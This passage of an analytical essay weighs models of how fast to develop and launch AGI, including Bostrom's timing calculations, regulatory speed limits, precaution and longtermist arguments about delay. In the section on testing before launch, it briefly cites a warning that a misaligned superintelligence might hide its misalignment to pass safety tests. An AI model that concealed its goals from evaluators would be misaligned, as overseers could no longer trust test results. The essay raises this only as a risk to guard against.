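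AGI seems to raise both kinds of question. Researchers can learn a lot about how models form goals by studying existing models, much as in the plant survey. Whether people could control a superintelligence is more like the oil question. Here it matters a great deal whether there is an equivalent of the small well, a system advanced enough to be informative but weak enough that people could recover from a mistake.

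### Three models of learning about harm

Economists have since applied this reasoning to AI, and they reach different advice mostly because they make different assumptions about learning.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster at some random date, and some sectors that have switched by then can't switch back. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. In the paper's numerical example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to appear. The formula then implies that the estimated chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40.

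A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from being unable to switch back, so the least dangerous sectors go first and the others follow as confidence grows. In the example, half of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

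Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why, surprisingly, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. First, they assume that damage grows with the technology's capability, so a faster-improving technology does more harm when it goes wrong. Second, when benefits grow nearly as fast as people discount the future, most of the value lies far ahead, so a few years of delay lose little of it. In sectors where the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually.

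In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner learns only from the passage of time, no matter how few sectors use the technology. The technology also keeps improving at a fixed rate, so the model addresses how fast to deploy AI but not whether to slow capability research. It doesn't describe extinction either, because the economy continues after a disaster and the planner can still respond. Its finding that firms adopt too early when they bear only part of the damage does seem to apply to AGI. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

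Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changed the assumption about learning. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that uses AI in the first period, so nobody learns anything if nobody uses AI.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that at full use AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 52% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 2 per period. Ignore discounting. On average AI loses 0.04 per period, so a planner who couldn't learn would not adopt it. But if adoption is reversible, full use in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, and the planner keeps it only if it is harmless. That is worth −0.04 + 0.48 = 0.44, so even a mildly pessimistic planner should try it. If adoption is irreversible, full use loses 0.08 over the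 two periods. The planner then does best by first adopting AI in about 46% of the economy, because this often reveals any harm while more than half of the economy is still not using AI. The expected gain is about 0.07.

Gans compares his "learning by doing" with the learning Acemoglu and Lensman assumed, which he calls "lab learning". He shows how the chance to learn changes early adoption, compared with a world where nobody can learn. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI on present evidence.

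| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists don't change |

Gans has a strong case for the harms he had in mind, which were lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, because nobody can find out in a laboratory what a chatbot does to a school system over five years. But his argument for speed is strongest when people can reverse their mistakes, and those worried about AGI deny that they could. The 46% solution doesn't transfer easily either, because nobody can build 46% of a superintelligence and observe the results. The nearest equivalents are building weaker systems or testing a strong one under confinement. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes something like this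 for AI products. A regulator first chooses between immediate release and a trial in a sandbox, then uses the results of any trial to approve or withdraw the product. Testing a strong system this way would require a sandbox it couldn't escape.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that can raise the level of a technology but never lower it. People learn more both as the level rises and as time passes, and some side effects may show only when the level is high enough and enough time has passed. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It also gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, so it is too willing to gamble.

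The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or exactly what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that an adaptive speed limit gives society the best worst-case result across all the things the firm might know and want. At each date, the regulator caps the technology at the level she would choose if she controlled it herself and had only public information. She revises the cap as news arrives, and the firm is free to do as it likes below it.

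In outline, the proof compares the speed limit with the path the regulator would have chosen herself. If the firm knows nothing that she doesn't, no rule can beat that path, so no rule can guarantee more than it does. The speed limit guarantees at least as much, because a firm that moves as fast as the cap allows follows her path, and a firm that stays below the cap has either seen something worrying or wants to wait for more news. If a firm this keen to gamble would rather hold back, society gains from its caution too. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon halfway.

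That is a good argument for a type of rule, but not for a particular speed. The regulator plans for the worst case only with respect to what the firm knows and wants. She still needs her own estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful and how much is at stake, and depending on those estimates the cap could be zero or so high that it stops nobody. The argument also assumes a single firm. If there were a rival outside her control, as in the two-country race modeled in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), her cap might only change who develops the technology first.

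Koh and Sanguanmoo add that a speed limit can allow time to make the technology safer, and that their results still hold if a harmful technology can become harmless while people work on it. How quickly that happens depends on the productivity of safety research, which Gan (2026) treats as unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

With hindsight, they consider the 2023 pause letter premature, because the more powerful models built since then have done no significant harm and have taught people a great deal. That is a fair judgment of those models. Their safety record is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the absence of disasters so far is reassuring only if the dangers of superintelligence would have begun to show by now.

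### Precaution and its mirror image

All three models need probabilities, and many people doubt that anyone has usable ones for AGI. The precautionary principle seems to offer a way to decide without them. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics is the precautionary principle helpful* quotes the Wingspread Declaration's version, in which a threat of harm justifies precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect, and the activity's proponents bear the burden of proof.

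*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article, applies the principle to extinction from AI. It argues that scientific uncertainty doesn't excuse governments from acting, since conclusive evidence may come too late, and that the right to life obliges them to regulate. The point about uncertainty is hard to fault, because a 10% chance of catastrophe is worth a lot of effort to avoid even if nobody can rule out that the figure is 3%. But this doesn't settle how much to slow down, and the article also calls AI's benefits too great to give up.

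Putting the burden of proof on developers is a much stronger demand. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that a principle this strong "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. Halting AGI could leave people to die of diseases it might have cured, or leave humanity without help against other dangers, so nobody could prove that a halt was harmless either.

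A defender could reply that the principle should cover only catastrophes, and that people who lack probabilities should pick the option whose worst case is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* discusses risks that nobody can put a probability on, and mentions AI as a possible example. It acknowledges maximin's appeal but warns that removing the worst case can impose large risks of its own or eliminate "miracles". For AGI, the rule's result also depends heavily on which outcomes count as possible. If a world without AGI is safe, maximin rules out AGI forever, however small the danger becomes. If that world could also end in catastrophe, through nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, both options have the same worst case and maximin favors neither.

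Some people reverse the argument for precaution and claim that delay is the grave risk. Andreessen, for example, calls slowing AI a form of murder. Sunstein's objection to precaution applies equally to a rule that nobody may slow AGI without proof that the delay is harmless. But the claim is partly right, because delay also does irreversible harm. People who die during a pause cannot be brought back, so a pause does not keep every option open.

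But the loss from delay grows with its length and stops growing when the delay ends, whereas a catastrophe takes everything at once and leaves no one to correct the mistake. In the earlier example, a year's wait loses less than one point, while a bad outcome is 200 points worse than a good one. This asymmetry favors caution when the wait is short and people are likely to learn something from it. It gives much less support to waiting for proof of safety, because if Goertzel was right that nobody can supply such proof, the wait never ends and the whole benefit is lost. The asymmetry also weakens if the world faces other catastrophes during the wait.

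In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock try to preserve the option of slowing AI development later without delaying it now. They want governments to build regulatory capacity now, through reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, pre-release model testing and legal definitions that officials can update quickly, but to avoid heavy restrictions until the need is clear. They assume that AI's benefits will probably outweigh its risks and that institutions take a long time to build. They point out that a pessimist could reject the first assumption and still want the institutions.

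Being ready to slow development later seems to offer protection while giving up little now, but it works only if officials see the danger before somebody takes an irreversible step and still have time to act. When AI does much of the research that produces the next AI, the time between seeing the danger and that step could be short. A government that expects this has a reason to start slowing development before the evidence is clear.

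## What would delay cost the people alive today?

The examples so far took one point off the good outcome for each year of delay only to keep the arithmetic easy. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to estimate how much delay would harm people already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year, most of them from aging and disease. If a superintelligence could cure both, delaying it by a year would mean losing most of those 62 million people, who would gain nothing from the extra safety.

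Bostrom has warned for more than twenty years that AI could wipe out humanity, and he still thinks it might. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation. Without it, the patient might live for several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation could kill the patient today, but it could also give them many more years in better health. A sensible patient would ask how dangerous the operation is now and whether a better surgeon is on the way. In reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom writes that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it. He also rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which other writers have used to argue that nobody should take such a risk. His objection is that a person who declines to play Russian roulette is safe.

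Bostrom does the calculation from a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts the lives of possible future people, which makes extinction a far greater loss. He leaves that analysis for later work. He also sets aside considerations he calls arcane, such as whether we live in a simulation and whether AI systems have moral status.

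### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Suppose a successful launch gave everyone the health of a 20-year-old permanently. Healthy people of that age in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and at that constant rate a person would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

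(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%.

The general version allows for other death rates and for changes in the quality of life. Let m0 be a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m1 the yearly risk after a successful launch. Let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. A person with a constant yearly risk m lives another 1/m years on average, so launching today beats never launching when (1 − x)q1/m1 is greater than q0/m0. Rearranging gives

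x < 1 − (q0 m1) / (q1 m0).

With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and no change in quality, the threshold is the 97% given earlier. If superintelligence added only 20 years to a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, m1 would be 1/60 and the threshold would fall to 33%.

| Quality of life after launch | Threshold if people then live 1,400 years | Threshold if people then live 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
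| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

These thresholds are for the chance that a launch kills everyone. Bostrom adds that the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

The 97% has attracted a lot of attention, but it doesn't help anyone choose a launch date.

### When to stop waiting

In Bostrom's timing model, safety work reduces the risk p by a proportion s each year. Suppose people could launch today but are thinking of waiting one more year. Launching today would give each of them (1 − p)/m1 years of life on average. Waiting changes that in three ways:

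- Each person gets about one more year of ordinary life.
- A fraction m0 of them die during the year and miss the launch, which loses m0(1 − p)/m1 years per person.
- The risk falls by sp, which gains sp/m1 years per person.

The best moment to launch is when the loss has grown to equal the two gains. Multiplying everything by m1 gives the rule

sp = m0(1 − p) − m1.

Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk by more than the chance that a person dies during that year and misses a launch that would have gone well. A small amount is first subtracted from that chance to account for the extra year of ordinary life.

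With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and s = 0.1, solving the rule for the risk p gives (m0 − m1)/(m0 + s), or 19.4%. At that level, another year of delay would lower the risk by 1.94 percentage points, which equals the right side of the rule. A risk that starts at 50% falls to 19.4% after about 9.5 years.

Bostrom's own answer differs slightly because he treats "10% a year" as an annual figure, like interest paid once a year. The matching continuous rate, r, is 10.5%. For a starting risk p0, his formula for the best date is

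t = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)].

In the model, this means launching after 9.4 years, at a risk of 18.6%. About 21% of the people alive at the start die during the wait, but a person's chance of living to see a successful launch still rises from 50% to 64%.

Both very fast and very slow safety progress shorten the best delay. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, but only 1.7 years if it falls by 90% a year, because the work is soon done. If it falls by 1% a year, launching at once is best, because waiting achieves too little. Launching at once is also best when the starting risk is 5%, unless the risk falls much faster than 10% a year. The best delay reaches several decades only when the starting risk is extremely high and progress is slow. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the table in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*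 wrongly gives 14.3 years instead of the formula's 31.4, as a reader who rebuilt the model pointed out under the forum version.

Damon Binder published a simpler model in 2021, which Bostrom cites. Binder wanted to maximize humanity's chance of survival, so his rule uses the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI, whereas Bostrom's uses the yearly risk that a person dies. Binder's rule also has no m1, because it counts only whether humanity reaches a safe future. If the other extinction risks add up to 0.1% a year and AI risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when AI risk has fallen to about 1%. Bostrom's 19% is much higher mainly because a person's yearly risk of dying is far higher than humanity's yearly risk of extinction from other causes.

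In Binder's model, a government that fears its own destruction faces a higher background risk than humanity does, so it may rationally launch AGI when the AI risk is still too high for everyone else. A new safety technique could then make extinction more likely by reducing the AI risk just enough for that government to go ahead.

### Discounting, quality and caution

Bostrom next applies a discount rate of 3%, so a year of life counts for 3% less for each year it lies in the future. Living for centuries then matters much less, while the danger of dying soon matters almost as much as before. In the choice between launching today and never launching, the threshold falls from 97% to about 44%.

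Bostrom then supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, which makes people more willing to launch. Finally, he adds risk aversion. Few people would flip a coin to double their remaining years or die immediately, which suggests they value each additional year a little less than the one before. He takes the strength of this effect from research in health economics.

Each row below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

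| Assumption | 5% risk, falling 10% a year | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now |
| 3% discount rate | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now |
| Risk aversion | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

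Bostrom concludes that the adjustments don't overturn the basic pattern of modest delays. That holds fairly well when safety improves by 10% a year, but not in the last column, where the recommendation changes from launching now to waiting 29 years and then back to launching now.

A better future doesn't always justify hurrying. With a 3% discount rate and safety improving at 10% a year, people should not launch while the risk of failure is above about 34%, even if life after launch would be infinitely good. If the risk starts at 50%, they should wait about three and a half years, because a failed launch would deprive them of the better life they were hurrying to reach.

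A higher discount rate can also lengthen or shorten the best wait. If life after launch is longer but no better, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait in the 50% case from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life is also twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

### Bostrom's death rate is too high for a short delay

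All these results assume a yearly death risk of 2.5%. That gives the right average of 40 years of remaining life, but it would mean about 200 million deaths a year in a world of just over 8 billion people, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged, so their risk of death is low now and will be high later. Bostrom spreads that risk evenly over their lives, which makes the next few years look much deadlier than they are.

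His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.76% of the population a year. With that rate in the timing rule, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to about 6% rather than 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, the wait is about 20 years instead of 9.4. It should be somewhat shorter than 20 years, because today's population would die at a higher rate as it aged. With the 3% discount rate and a life twice as good after launch, the same change in the death rate lengthens the wait from 6.7 to about 11 years.

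Adding the danger of war and pandemics to ordinary deaths would justify the 2.5% figure only if there were about a 1.7% chance, every year, of a disaster that killed everyone. The basic argument still holds after the correction, since 62 million deaths a year is an enormous loss, but delay would do considerably less harm than Bostrom's tables suggest.

### Fast to AGI, then a pause

Bostrom thinks the rate of safety progress will change once AGI exists, rather than staying steady as assumed so far. Before then, researchers work with weaker systems and must guess which methods will carry over to AGI. Afterwards, they can study the actual system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He therefore expects a burst of progress that slows as researchers solve the easier problems. He divides the delay into the time until AGI is technically ready and a deliberate pause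 between that point and full deployment.

In one of his eight scenarios, AGI is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. If the risk starts at 50%, it is about 39% when AGI arrives, 27% four months later and 20% a year after that. The best time to launch is then, after a pause of 1.3 years, because the risk would now fall too slowly for a longer wait to be worth the deaths in the meantime.

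Bostrom then considers speeding up the arrival of AGI as well. In this scenario, the best plan is to skip the five-year wait for AGI and still pause for 1.3 years once it arrives. People would launch five years sooner, but the risk would be 26% instead of 20%. If the starting risk is 80% or more, speeding up no longer helps in this scenario. Across all eight scenarios, the best pause after AGI usually lasts between a few months and a few years.

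The advice to pause once AGI arrives is more secure than the advice to hurry towards it. If safety work is most productive just after AGI arrives, a pause then is valuable however AGI was reached. The advice to hurry also requires that the years before AGI add too little safety to make up for the deaths during them. Bostrom assumes the rates of safety progress in both periods rather than measuring them. With a death rate of 0.76% instead of 2.5% in his formulas, using all five years in the scenario above comes out slightly better than skipping them.

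The pause also requires a developer that has AGI and is able to hold off on using it. Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind of pause is one where the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, but he estimates that current leads are a few months. A company that followed his advice to develop AGI quickly could therefore have no time left to pause. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, including an overhang of unused chips and algorithms.

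Changes in the death rate during the pause would also matter. Systems just short of AGI might help people make biological weapons or start wars, which would make waiting more dangerous. A treatment for aging would make waiting safer. If scientists became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, people could wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of dying than they would face in ten years at today's rates.

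### Testing before launch

The models above assume that everyone knows the risk. In another version, nobody knows the risk when AGI arrives, and it is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Developers run a test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 95% risk will fail almost every test. Systems with a 10% or 20% risk will both usually pass, so the tests are better at finding very dangerous systems than at confirming that a system is fairly safe.

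Developers then do best to launch early after a run of passes and late after a run of failures. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing improves the expected result in all eight scenarios, but always by less than 4%. This improvement is option value, so it disappears if the developers would ignore the test results.

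The tests in this model are crude, but they are informative because dangerous systems fail them more often than safe ones. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment. If so, the most dangerous systems could pass most often, and a run of passes would be a bad reason to launch early.

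### Whose delay is it?

Different people would choose different launch dates. The old and the sick may not live to see a later launch, and people with hard lives have less to lose from a failure and more to gain from a success. Young, healthy and comfortable people would lose less by waiting. Many policy analysts are prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, and Bostrom argues that this weighting makes the best launch date earlier. Poor countries have younger populations, but their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

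Bostrom considers an exception, what he calls the "full cup" view, on which living much past 70 adds little to a life. If so, the best launch date would be considerably later, because the old have already had their share of life and a failed launch would deprive the young of theirs. He thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it, which superintelligence might remove. He cites Tsevat and colleagues (1998), who asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most.

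That is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but much weaker evidence that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so. Bostrom accepts that grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but points out that younger people may want an earlier one for their parents. He guesses that these preferences roughly cancel out.

### The objections

Most of the criticism is about what Bostrom left out. Jan Kulveit, commenting on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objected that even people who exist now want more than a long and pleasant life. They also want their children to do well and the world not to end. Another commenter compared Bostrom's chosen view to that of a sociopath who would kill anyone to stay alive, and argued that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality.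 The go/no-go model roughly implies this, since any method with more than about a 3% chance of working would have justified risking humanity's survival.

Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it deserves some weight in a "moral parliament" of different views, and that examining one view at a time is a reasonable way to make progress on a hard problem. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their current citizens than about everyone who might ever live. His critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Another commenter doubted that ordinary people care much about humanity's distant future, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people didn't find extinction uniquely bad when asked directly.

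Someone who holds a mostly person-affecting view but cares a little about later generations could still reject Bostrom's timing. The reader who found the error in Bostrom's table also asked what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy to make the launch safer for those who come after them. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%.

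Other readers worried about the assumption of huge life extension. One said that Bostrom could just as well have chosen a million years and made almost every case "launch now". Bostrom admitted that he had picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate that life expectancy rises even at high levels of risk. In the timing model, though, assuming a longer life than that hardly changes the result. When safety improves by 10% a year, the best risk at which to launch would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2% if people who survived the launch never died. But if superintelligence added only 20 years of life, people should wait until the risk had fallen to about 6%, which would take almost 20 years from a starting risk of 50%.

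Bostrom says that life extension without superintelligence could considerably delay the best launch date, but a critic complained that he never estimates how likely it is. He answered that longevity research would be a good way to reduce what people lose by waiting, that progress had been slow, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He gave no probability, so anyone who thinks scientists will probably learn to treat aging within a few decades should add years to his estimates of the best launch date.

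The models also assume that everyone shares the benefits. Suppose only a tenth of people got the 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, so the go/no-go threshold would still be high, at 77%, even though nine out of ten people would be risking their lives for no gain. The models don't include outcomes worse than death either. One commenter feared that the people who controlled a superintelligence might use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and living longer would not make that future attractive.

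The comparison with surgery works least well on consent. A heart patient risks only their own life and can refuse the operation, whereas a failed launch would kill people who never agreed to it. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. He also guesses, without citing a survey, that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000.

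Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that one can work out what is good for a patient without claiming the right to decide for them. That is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but doctors normally respect an informed refusal even when the operation would lengthen the patient's life, so the calculation can't justify a launch that most people oppose. A pause raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because some dying people would rather take the risk and haven't agreed to wait.

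Another reader tested the go/no-go model with a deliberately horrible offer to kill 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be the same as with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives that long. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology develop. Both points are reasonable, but they also mean that life expectancy alone is a poor guide to the decision.

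Kulveit and Häggström both expect people to quote the paper as a case for acceleration, while Bostrom can say that he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström finds this infuriating and says the thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares. He worries especially about Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who already wants to press ahead. Bostrom conceded that such misuse was plausible and said he had no special talent for staying on message.

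He does say that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. But he also says without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison, and ends with a motto that is easy to repeat. In the working paper he calls it "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, while in the forum version he calls it only "plausible". The weaker word fits his results better. For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, every set of assumptions in the table above gives a best wait of more than six years, even with a death rate that overstates the harm of waiting.

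## What would delay cost or save for later generations?

Bostrom's timing model counts only people alive today. Häggström finds this very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work on the huge number of people who could live in the far future helped found longtermism, the view that we should care a great deal about effects on distant generations. One of those earlier papers, *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), estimates how much would be lost through delay if all those possible people counted. The loss is enormous, but Bostrom still concluded that safety matters more than speed.

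### Ten trillion lives a second

Stars are burning now with nobody around to use most of their energy. Bostrom pointed out that an advanced civilization could use it to support people with good lives, so every moment before humanity settles space wastes some of those lives. To estimate how many, he took the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and contains about 10¹³ stars. Engineers have outlined technology that might turn one star's output into 10⁴² computer operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. If a simulated brain has experiences like ours, the supercluster could support

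10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

people at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second. For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, Bostrom also assumed ten billion biological humans around each star. That still gives more than ten trillion lives lost per second.

This looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would seem to do more good by bringing space settlement forward one second than by supporting almost any charity. Anyone else who adds up the good in different lives and doesn't discount the future much would have to agree.

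### Why one percentage point is worth ten million years

Bostrom replies that humanity might never settle space. He claims that lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He doesn't write out the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct.

Let P be the chance that humanity eventually settles space, T the number of years the settled civilization would last, and v the value of each of those years. The expected value is PvT. A delay of d years loses Pvd, and raising P by one percentage point gains 0.01vT. The two are equal when

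d = 0.01T / P.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years and P is close to 1, the delay is ten million years. If P is 50%, it is twenty million. The value v cancels out of the formula, so the result is the same whether each second of delay loses ten trillion lives or 10²⁹. More lives increase the loss from delay and the loss from extinction in the same proportion.

The formula also implies that a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about one part in a billion. That is true only if nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime. The table assumes that the risk from AI is 20% and that a successful superintelligence would end other dangers. It shows how much a year of delay would have to lower the AI risk to be worthwhile. The first row uses Bostrom's 2026 rule with the actual death rate of 0.76%.

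| Who counts | Yearly chance of extinction from other causes | Required fall in AI risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | Ignored | 0.5 |
| All later generations | None | Less than 0.0000001 |
| All later generations | 0.01% | 0.008 |
| All later generations | 0.1% | 0.08 |

For later generations, almost all the harm from delay comes from the risk that humanity goes extinct while waiting, as in Binder's model. The lost lives described at the start of Bostrom's paper add very little to that harm.

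The phrase "astronomical waste" originally meant the loss from settling space late, but according to the forum encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste*, people who cite it now usually mean the loss from never settling space.

### If progress also brings the end closer

Bostrom's argument about lives lost to delay assumes that the stars will burn out on the same date however fast humanity progresses. The philosopher Toby Ord examines what happens without that assumption in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by the research group Forethought. He treats the value of the future as the area under a curve of how well things are going at each moment, a method he explains more fully in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He then imagines a burst of progress that moves everything forward by one year, including science, the economy, institutions and morals.

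Suppose the quality of life is 10 points this year, rises by one point a year, and humanity has five years left.

| | Quality of life in each remaining year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No burst of progress | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 60 |
| Burst of progress, same end date | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 | 65 |
| Burst of progress, end comes a year sooner | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 50 |

If progress speeds up by a year and the end date is fixed, for example by an asteroid or the death of the sun, humanity skips a year at today's quality and gains one at the final quality. But if progress leads to the end, for example through a weapon that somebody will eventually invent, the end also comes a year sooner and humanity gains nothing for the year it skipped. Ord compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one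 song fewer.

Ord doesn't say which kind of end is more likely. He stresses that historians' evidence of past benefits can't settle whether progress is good, not that progress is bad. Economists often miss the problem because their models assume an endless future or discount later years. Progress still looks good at a high enough discount rate, but only because that rate gives so little weight to the people who lose out at the end.

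Hurrying can still have a positive expected value even if the end will probably move. If the final year would be 100 times as good as this one, a person who is 90% sure that the end will move should expect hurrying to gain the equivalent of nine of today's years (0.1 × 100 − 1). This gain is tiny compared with the millions of years that Bostrom equates with one percentage point of risk.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, similarly argued in 2014 that faster progress would matter little to our distant descendants. He agreed that progress has made life much better so far, and thought most people underestimate how much growth helps the living, but he didn't think it followed that more progress must be very valuable. Growth has to level off. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that if it continued at 1% of its present rate for 1% of the sun's remaining life, each atom in the galaxy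 would have to be worth 10¹⁴⁰ times as much as all of modern society. Our distant descendants will therefore live in a world where progress has largely finished, whether or not it finished a century earlier. Christiano wrote that replacing the world of 1800 with that of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century much more pleasant, but that the same things would then have happened 100 years sooner.

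Christiano's argument depends on people causing most of the dangers they face, so that faster progress brings both the problems and the means of solving them sooner. One reader objected that the timing of threats such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and hostile aliens doesn't depend on human progress, and that a more advanced civilization would be more likely to survive them. Christiano estimated their combined risk at less than 0.01% a year. The reader replied that even this rate adds up to about 10% over a thousand years. That is correct, but a one-year delay adds only one year of this risk, so lowering AI risk by 0.01 percentage points would be enough to make the delay worthwhile.

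Christiano thought faster AI would be a huge benefit to people alive now. For the long run, he thought it was more important to understand where AI was going, and that the relative pace of different kinds of progress mattered about ten times as much as the overall pace.

In practice, nobody can speed up everything evenly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while people go on thinking at the same speed. If the last hundred years had been squeezed into ten, they write, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They don't claim that such a pace would be worse overall, but they do expect human decisions to lag behind. If they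 are right, faster AI is a poor example of the even progress in Ord's model, because it would advance weapons more than diplomacy.

### Do people who may never exist count?

People who hold a person-affecting view reject the premise of Bostrom's calculation, because they think someone who never exists can't lose anything. Future people also can't easily complain about the speed we choose. Almost any major decision changes who meets whom and which sperm fertilizes which egg, so if we had chosen a different speed, other people would have been born instead of them.

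Bostrom considered this view in 2003. He wrote that if nobody now living will survive to see space settled, extinction is bad because it takes about 40 years from each living person, a disaster comparable to world poverty. But if there is even a 1% chance that some people alive today could live long enough to benefit, they have a great deal to lose from both extinction and delay. They would have to balance the two, a problem he returned to in his 2026 paper.

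A strict person-affecting view would let us excuse a policy that made everyone born after 2100 miserable, because without the policy different people would have been born. Most people would want to object on behalf of those who suffer. They could do so without accepting that it is a loss comparable to a death when a happy person is never born, so rejecting the strict view doesn't commit them to Bostrom's arithmetic.

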